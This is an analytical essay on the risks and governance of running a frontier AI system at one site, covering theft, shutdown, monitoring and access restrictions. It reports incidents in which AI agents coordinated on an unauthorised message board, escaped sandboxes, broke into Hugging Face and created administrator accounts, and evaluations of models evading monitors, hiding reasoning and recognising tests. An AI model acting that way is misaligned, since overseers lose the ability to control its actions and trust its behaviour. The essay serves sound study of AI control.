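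The number of sites should affect an attacker's effort when the aim is sabotage. Suppose that a single site has a 10% chance of being destroyed because it is such a valuable target, and that adding a second site brings the risk at each back to 5%. The second site then cuts the chance of a total shutdown from 10% to 0.25%. A second site would be worth having unless a theft were about five times as bad as a shutdown.

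A state that is prepared to bomb one site may be prepared to bomb two at once. If there is a 3% chance each year of a war in which the enemy destroys every site it knows about, a second known site can't bring the annual risk of a shutdown below 3%. It would still help against fires, floods and saboteurs who can reach only one place. Against a major power, the operator would have to rely on air defences, the threat of retaliation, or a second site that the enemy couldn't find. Very large data centres are hard to hide.

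### What backup weights can't replace

The operator of a single site could keep spare copies of the weights elsewhere without running them. Unlike G-Drive's data, the copies would be easy to store, since a terabyte fits on one ordinary disk. The operator could also encrypt them and divide the key among several people or governments, as described earlier, so a thief who stole a disk would get nothing useful. A stored copy therefore adds much less theft risk than a second running site. An operator that kept no spare copy could lose the model in a fire and have to train it again.

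The spare copy is useless without chips to run it on. If Colossus 2 were the only site and burned down, the operator would need about 1.5 million H100 equivalents to replace it. Justin Copie, head of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce capacity for running AI already is. A government could order other companies to hand over their chips, but those chips would be in buildings with much weaker security. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add the slowest parts of SL5 to a building at short notice. The operator would have to choose between going months without the system and running it for months where spies could reach it more easily.

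To keep running at full capacity after losing a site, an operator has to buy spare chips in advance. With two sites, each must be able to carry the whole load, so the operator needs twice as many chips as the load requires. With five sites, each must be able to carry a quarter of the load, so the operator needs only 25% more. Using more sites therefore lowers the cost of protecting against a breakdown, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the system from.

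A standby site would be a compromise. The operator could build a second SL5 facility far from the first, use its chips for weaker models in normal times, and bring in the strongest model's weights only if the first site failed. The system would still run at only one site at a time, so the risk of theft would stay close to 2%, and an interruption might last days instead of months. The operator would have to pay for SL5 security that the second site rarely needed. Users of the weaker models would also lose service, perhaps for a year, whenever the strongest model had to run there.

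## Whether one site makes an AI system easier to contain

A standby site keeps the system available after an accident, but it also gives the system somewhere else to run when people want to stop it. People who worry that the AI could become dangerous therefore have a reason to want only one site. If every instance runs in one known building, inspectors know where to go and somebody can cut the power.

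Operators normally stop an AI system's instances by sending commands to the machines they run on. A system that had taken over those machines could block the commands, but it could not run without electricity. If it ran at a single site, people would have to disconnect the grid supply, generators and batteries only there.

Containing the system by shutting it down works only if no copies are running elsewhere. Somebody also has to notice the danger in time, somebody with the authority to shut the system down has to do so, and society has to be able to cope without it. Running the system at a single site helps ensure that there are no other copies, as long as nobody has stolen the weights, but it does much less to help people notice the danger, act on it or cope without the system.

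### How dependence makes a shutdown harder

Evidence that an AI system is out of control will probably be ambiguous at first, so whoever decides has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain one. Suppose that a shutdown costs C, that leaving a dangerous system running would cost H, and that p is the chance that the system is dangerous. A shutdown is worthwhile if

p × H > C, which means p > C ÷ H

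Suppose H is $10 trillion. If only a few thousand researchers use the system, a week without it might cost $1 billion, and the operator should shut it down once the chance of catastrophe passes 1 in 10,000. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on it, a week without it might cost $500 billion, which raises the threshold to 5%. The system is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second case the operator would leave it running at a 4% chance of catastrophe.

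Dependence on the system also grows without anyone deciding it should. Each company that hands work to the system lets go of people who knew how to do it, so a shutdown becomes more disruptive every year. The operator could slow this by turning the system off for one announced day a month. That would reduce its output by about 3%, but customers would have to keep another way of doing the work. Weaker models at other sites, as in Brundage's plan, would also make a shutdown less disruptive.

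### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running several of its models without some of its usual safeguards to test how well they could hack. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so more to learn how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

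The agents did not have to move their weights to do this. An agent consists of a model, which runs on AI chips and writes commands, and an ordinary computer that carries out the commands. The commands can reach machines anywhere on the internet while the model stays where it is. In this case the commands reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

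It is not clear where the agents were running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud and doesn't name a data centre. In its technical report, OpenAI says it later removed copies of the model from the original research "locations". The plural suggests several stored copies, although they could all have been in one building. Putting everything in one building would not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out over a network.

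A site with no outside connection would have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had cut off direct internet access for many tasks, but it let agents install software from an internal store that was connected to the internet, and the agents got online through the store. Operators will often want to allow a similar connection, because customers' agents also need outside access.

#### How long it took to notice

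Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Responders link an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that OpenAI need not stop it |
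| July 5 | OpenAI takes the software store offline, which later wipes the message board |
| July 8 | Agents rebuild the board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The agents therefore had internet access for 11 days in July before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Under the one-megabyte-a-second limit described earlier, a thief would need about 12 days to copy out a terabyte of weights. That limit would do little to protect an operator that took as long as OpenAI did to notice a problem.

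The decision on June 27 is more worrying than the slow detection. Responders had already found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Stopping the test would have inconvenienced some researchers but no customers. If staff can misjudge a case where a shutdown would disrupt so little, they will find it much harder to order one that closes hospitals.

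OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stix and colleagues also want companies to agree with governments on emergency procedures in advance.

Thirty minutes is fast for people but could be slow for a site like the one Amodei describes, where each instance, at ten times human speed, would do five hours of work in that time. If all 11 million instances from the earlier estimate took part, they would do 55 million hours of work, which would take one person about 27,500 years full-time. Only a small minority took part in the Hugging Face case, but even 1,200 such agents would do about three years' work before the deadline. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically.

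#### What a power cut would have changed

Turning the agents off was slow too. By July 23, four days after the alert, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On July 29 they found and shut down another version of the model. This is the incident's best evidence for using a single site. If every version had been in one building, cutting the power would have stopped them all at once, including the one staff missed.

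A power cut would not have removed what the agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. OpenAI had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Those accounts were on OpenAI's own systems, where it could look for them, but agents had also stored material in an outside account and taken control of an application on another company's cloud. A more capable system could leave programs on thousands of computers around the world, and those programs would keep running after the system's own site lost power.

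### Noticing when the system hides what it does

Inspectors can't tell what an AI system is doing by looking at the machines. They need records of its actions and reasoning, but there are far too many for people to read. Even with only about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Operators can also be wrong about whether a system has an outside connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts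 found no others as serious.

Monitoring software can catch some of this as it happens. Usually, one advanced AI reviews another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

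In one test, AISI asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

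*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less prone to escape its sandbox in Anthropic's own controlled tests.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic measured the model's tendency to escape and AISI measured how well it can escape when asked. A model could become both better behaved and harder to catch. That would be fine as long as the good behaviour lasted, but monitors would be less likely to notice if it stopped.

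The model may also behave well in tests partly because it recognises them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so it is hard to know how far to trust the company's good results.

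Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down the parts that matter. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems without writing any working even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

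A single-site system with no rival would be even harder to monitor. The monitor would have to be either a weaker model, which the system might fool, or a copy of the system, which might share its faults.

### Whether keeping the system inside makes it safe

Some people at the leading companies think their best models should stay inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November and citing more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use.

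Mills's sources are anonymous, and they describe models that outsiders can't test. But their account fits the public record, since an internal-only model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because a developer's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly rates catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as unlikely to arise from outside use compared with internal use. In September, after the incidents in its hacking tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026).

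A developer's staff often use a less restricted model than its customers do. OpenAI gives customers versions with safety instructions and software that reviews an agent's actions before it takes them, but it did not use these protections in the July tests. When OpenAI later ran the hacking test with its ChatGPT set-up, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A system confined to its developer's building could therefore be more dangerous than the same system on public sale if the developer relaxed its protections because it had no customers.

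### The case for running no such system yet

Mills reports that some insiders would go further and stop training new models entirely. On that view, the system should not run at any site for now, so the choice between one site and ten would not arise.

The strongest evidence for this view is that problems can start before anyone decides to deploy a model, because the model already has to run during training. OpenAI's agents left their first notes to one another during training runs in May, and by the end of that month they had reached the internet. Keeping the finished model in a guarded building would have been too late to prevent this.

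One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, no monitor could confirm that the system in the building was safe, and people might see no reason to cut the power until it was too late. MIRI's plan for an international halt, described earlier, would not depend on anyone noticing the deception.

People who think the problem is fixable can point to specific causes. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task and stop instead of looking for a way around it. It also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate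 may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

These fixes would probably make a repeat of the same incident much less likely, but the number of instances at a large site limits how much they help. If one agent in 100 would attack outside systems under test conditions, and better safeguards cut this to one in 10,000, then 1,100 out of 11 million instances would still attack. The monitors would have to catch these 1,100, which is nearly as many as used OpenAI's message board.

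The disagreement is about whether safeguards can improve as fast as models' ability to get around them. AISI's results suggest that safeguards have recently been falling behind. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) similarly argues that companies rushed to lock their systems down after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. This is a reason for more caution with today's models, even though monitors still often catch them. If a system is far more capable than any rival, it is also a good reason to wait until monitors can reliably catch its attempts to evade them.

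Waiting also hinders safety research. Developers learned how agents conspire by watching them do it, and weaker models may not fail in the same ways as stronger ones. A halt would also require a way to stop everyone else from going ahead, as would a single facility.

### Fewer users and fewer testers

Keeping outsiders away from the system would prevent some harm. A customer might trick the system into helping with a crime, and every customer's connection gives the system another way to affect the outside world. But the 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI incidents described above all happened in training or testing, so barring customers would not have prevented any of them.

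Keeping outside testers away would be a more serious loss. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues write in *Loss of Oversight* that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The operator's staff can do all three, but they may share its blind spots and have reasons to play down what they find.

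Outside testing carries its own risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking test that AISI ran on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. AISI resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident.

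A single-site operator could reduce that risk by bringing testers to the system. Wijk and colleagues planned to work at OpenAI for two days but ended up working there for six. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. An operator could exclude the public and still let several independent teams work this way, which would be safer than excluding or admitting both groups.

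Outside testers now work largely on the companies' terms. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR investigation. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents or at least review the companies' investigations. Wijk and colleagues admit they were aware while writing that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. If only one company had a system worth testing, investigators would have more reason to worry about losing access.

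## Whether people outside would keep access

Outsiders other than investigators could also lose access to such a system. A bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Nairobi could use it only while the operator and the operator's government both allowed it. Brundage's plan would give outsiders several levels of access, but none would be much use if someone could withdraw it suddenly.

### How an operator or a government can keep people out

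The simplest way to control outside access is an approval list. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions: Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, with fewer. When the company updated both in September 2026, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

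Price keeps out some people who are not formally barred. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At 30 tokens a second, an agent would write 864,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would cost about $35 before any charge for input. An American software company could easily afford that, but many people in poorer countries earn less in a day. An operator with no rival could also charge much more.

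Operators can also ration capacity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the model returned in July after an interruption, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week and then had to buy credits. In the same announcement, the company promised the US government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

An operator can also block connections from particular countries, although users can hide their location by routing their traffic through another country. Checking citizenship is harder because a French engineer in Chicago may use the same office network and company account as American colleagues.

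A government can impose any of these limits by ordering the operator to apply them. It doesn't have to own the site or employ anyone who could run the system.

### How states use control of a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how global networks give some states power over others. In finance and on the internet, a few hubs handle so much of the traffic that other countries can't easily avoid them. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and can shut an adversary out, which the paper calls the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect".

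One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Those banks still had their staff, customers and deposits, but they could no longer easily pay anyone abroad.

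To control whether people outside keep access, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give the hub's owner orders.

A single-site AI system with no rival would be an extreme case of a hub. Every question would go to one operator, which could learn what weaknesses a foreign bank was worried about or what weapons a foreign army was designing. Operators already have safety reasons to keep records of what users ask. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The operator's government might demand such records.

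The host government could also gain a lot without cutting anyone off. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the practice as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. In a trade dispute, for example, the government might only need to mention that it was reviewing the other side's access.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and NVIDIA among the first partners.

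European banks and regulators soon wanted access too. On April 21 Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have it "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that giving European banks access might take days or weeks.

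On May 13, three weeks later, euro-area banks still didn't have access. Frank Elderson, who helps lead the European Central Bank's supervision of banks, told them that this was no excuse for inaction, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Meanwhile, large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses.

Both Anthropic and the US government had reasons to limit outside access. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and the lowest possible risk of leaks. Britain's AISI had a proven record, whereas the EU's AI Office was untested. The European Commission met the company four or five times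 without getting access. A bank without access would have struggled to tell whether the company or the government was keeping it out.

EU rules provide for simulated attacks on banks' systems, but ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that they don't require supervisors to guarantee access to the tools for running them. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

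In early June, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. It also added about 150 organisations in some 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, CPO Magazine reports. ENISA couldn't start immediately because it and Anthropic still had to agree on how it would use the model securely.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on June 9. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told the company by letter to bar every foreign national from both models, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Anthropic says Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available.

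The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

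Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, and it named eight of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but naming the models made it fairly easy for others to check. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the threat. S&P Global reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

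#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a statute that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

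Using a model remotely also probably does not count as exporting it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for the government, which is that rivals can use a model's answers to train their own. A foreign user who never sees the weights might still extract some of the model's abilities. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

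A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong case could not have prevented most of the order's effect, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and lawsuits take much longer.

#### Who kept access, and how service returned

Some Glasswing members never lost access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may be why the older Preview remained available. But Anthropic told ENISA that the agency would no longer get the access it had been offered, and didn't explain how it was choosing who would have access.

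On June 26 a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. All of these partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Commerce dropped the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones.

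The broadcaster DW reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and deal with them. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to report serious ways around the safeguards quickly.

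Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. According to Techzine, ENISA may use the model only for defence. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before ENISA got Mythos 5. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun in August, which may have helped ENISA get access, although a Commission spokesperson credited "constructive collaboration".

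By then, the US government informally got access first, followed by American companies that run critical infrastructure and then approved foreigners, while the public had the version with more safeguards. No statute set that order. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a proper licensing system if the government is going to switch models on and off, and Anthropic has also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

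### Why more buildings would not have helped

Fable 5 ran at more than one site, and customers could use it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. One letter still stopped it everywhere, because access depended on the company that controlled the model and the government that could give the company orders. If Anthropic had run another copy in Paris, it would have had to bar foreigners from that one too.

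A copy in Paris might still have given the French government some bargaining power, because the government could have threatened to seize the chips or ordered local staff to keep the service running. With a single site in the United States, it would have had nothing to seize. A single site therefore makes a cut-off somewhat easier to enforce, but adding sites does little for foreign users as long as one operator controls every copy.

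An analysis published by IAPP argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. Americans lost access too, and the order probably covered foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This reading of the shutdown is plausible, but access was restored less evenly. American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from June 26, while ENISA waited until September.

### What the restrictions gained and cost

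Limiting Mythos Preview to a few organisations gave them time to repair software before criminals had an equally good tool. Much of the benefit went to people outside the programme. If a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer.

That doesn't help with software that only the Milan bank uses. Nobody else is likely to test its old payment system, and an attacker needs only one way in. European officials were also angry that Mythos had found flaws in systems their countries relied on every day while no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web (2026).

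The June order is harder to justify. It took Fable 5 away from people defending computer systems as well as from attackers, and attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the shutdown "an own goal". CEPA, another think tank, says it hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

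The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how serious the problem was. If the method had given users access to everything Mythos 5 could do, hundreds of millions of people would have had an excellent hacking tool, and preventing that would have justified 18 days without Fable 5. But Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours looking for such a general method without finding one, and the government could have asked to see the comparison with other models before acting.

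If the system had no rival, cutting off access would prevent more harm, because attackers could not turn to a similar model. Defenders could not either, and anyone left out would be much worse off than European banks were in 2026.

If the world had only one such system, its customers would have nowhere else to go, which would also remove a restraint on the government. Normally, a state that keeps closing a hub gives the hub's customers a reason to build or find another. Rozenshtein thinks this is partly why Washington wanted to settle the dispute quickly, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

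### Could outsiders protect themselves?

#### A second supplier

The EU already has a second supplier. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA could also use two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun sharing an earlier model with EU authorities in May, while Anthropic was still withholding access.

A second supplier would protect a customer against an order that named one company, as the June order did, but the customer would still have to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises companies to find every internal tool that sends requests to the model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically. It also advises them to check that the replacement meets their own rules and their promises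 to customers.

Turning to OpenAI would not protect the customer against a US government order to the whole industry, because OpenAI is American too. On June 26 a second American developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with the government. Washington could not give orders to a Chinese supplier, but a European bank might not want a Chinese company's AI to examine its defences, and the Chinese government can issue orders as well.

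If no comparable system existed, a second supplier could offer only a weaker model. That model might be good enough to handle insurance claims, but it would be much less useful for defending against an attacker who had the strongest one.

#### A national system

A model that a country's own companies have trained and run at home would stay available even if a foreign government ordered access cut off. That government could stop sales of new chips, but the installed ones would normally keep working.

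Europe has developers such as Mistral AI in France, but Schaefer says they are far behind American companies in both models and funding for data centres. In July the Commission proposed an AI cybersecurity plan while Europe depended on American models (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). Smaller countries would have to share a system and agree on which of them could cut off another's access.

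If the foreign system had no equal, the national one would be weaker, and how much that mattered would depend on how soon it could catch up. It would still be worth having, because it could keep essential services running and so make the country harder to threaten with a loss of access. For example, a hospital that lost the world's best AI would need a system that can read scans and schedule operations, and last year's model may do that well.

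#### A contract that guarantees access

A customer could ask for a minimum amount of capacity, a maximum price and six months' notice before the operator ends the service. Such terms would limit the operator's discretion. ENISA, for example, would have been in a stronger position if Anthropic had had to follow published criteria for who kept access.

A contract would not protect customers' access if the operator's government ordered the company to cut them off. The company could not lawfully disobey, and commercial contracts often excuse failures of this kind. Compensation would not help much either. A bank paying $1 million a year would be refunded about $49,000 for 18 days without access, and thieves who broke in during that time could take far more.

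A treaty would be stronger because it would bind the government itself. Forethought's plan, for example, promises remote use of the models to countries that follow the project's rules. The host could still break the treaty, but other governments could retaliate, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips. If no other system were comparable, the host might decide that sole use was worth the retaliation, and the other members would lose access even though they had a legal claim to it.

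#### A sealed copy abroad

The operator could also store an encrypted copy of the weights in a secure data centre abroad, on the understanding that the host could run it only if the operator's government cut off access. Unlike Belfield's licensed copies, which would run all the time, this copy would normally be idle.

The United States could prevent the arrangement at the start by refusing to let the weights leave the country. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, so the legal doubts about remote access would not apply. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the June controls, which said Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". A new order with the same wording could cover sending a copy to Germany, moving it on to France or transferring it to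 another organisation in Germany.

The value of a copy in Germany would depend on who could unlock it. If the chips needed a signal from the operator, the US government could forbid the operator to send it. If the German government could unlock the copy alone, no American order could disable it, but Germany could also use it whenever it liked. Dividing the key among several countries, as in Forethought's plan, would make misuse harder. But the guarantee would work only if the United States gave up its veto.

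The sealed copy would also become outdated. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, and every update to the copy would need another shipment that the US government could block. Like any second site, the store would make theft more likely, and it would make an emergency shutdown harder once the copy was running.

If no comparable system existed, a sealed copy would be the only one of these remedies that could give outsiders the same capability after an order. For that reason, it is probably also the remedy the host government would be least willing to allow.

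## Whether the operator can be held to rules

A contract, a treaty or a sealed copy protects outsiders only if someone can make the operator respect it. Sceptics ask what would stop a project with the world's strongest AI system from ignoring the rules once it no longer needed anyone's permission.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had full legal authority to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. Stix and colleagues cite this case as a warning that an oversight board is only as strong as its protection against being overruled or disbanded. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

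Altman won because the company could not run without its staff. The same kind of dependence can make leaders obey rules, whether they depend on staff or on whoever controls their money, decryption keys or electricity. Checks that rely on staff are strongest early, before AI has taken over much of the work. Harris and Harris want all the checks in place well before anyone needs them, because a small group could take over the project before the checks exist.

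### Who may give the system instructions

Current AI systems will usually act on a prompt from anyone who has access to them. Harris and Harris asked nuclear weapons specialists how a superintelligence project could be stricter about this. Nuclear forces, like such a project, have to react quickly, keep out spies and answer to elected leaders.

In some circumstances, base commanders or similar officers have delegated authority to order a nuclear launch without the president, subject to extra checks. An AI project's cyber operators would also need some delegated authority, because they would have to make some decisions very quickly. The project's designers would define those decisions narrowly and send the rest to someone more accountable to voters. They would also have to decide how many people must independently approve a major decision, and how to tell whether an approver is under duress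 or working for a foreign state.

The comparison with nuclear launches is weakest on the range of possible orders. A nuclear crew decides little more than where to aim and whether to launch, whereas an operator can ask an AI system for anything. If approvers sign off on "cyber defence" in general, an operator could use that approval to order an attack. Harris and Harris think the project would need to validate the actual prompts, but they don't say how. Each approval could cover the exact wording of one instruction, and the system could reject any other. That would work for a few major orders a day, but not for researchers who type hundreds of prompts.

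Harris and Harris would also forbid staff from querying the system alone if it became persuasive enough, because a second person might notice the system talking a colleague into something.

Nuclear procedures restrain the person at the top much less than they restrain subordinates. The American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the codes mainly confirm that the order is genuine. An AI project that copied these procedures would have good protection against a rogue engineer but little against a rogue president.

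### Two oversight bodies for a company

Stix and colleagues designed their framework for companies. It separates the people who test a system from those who decide who may use it. Most of the framework's designers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

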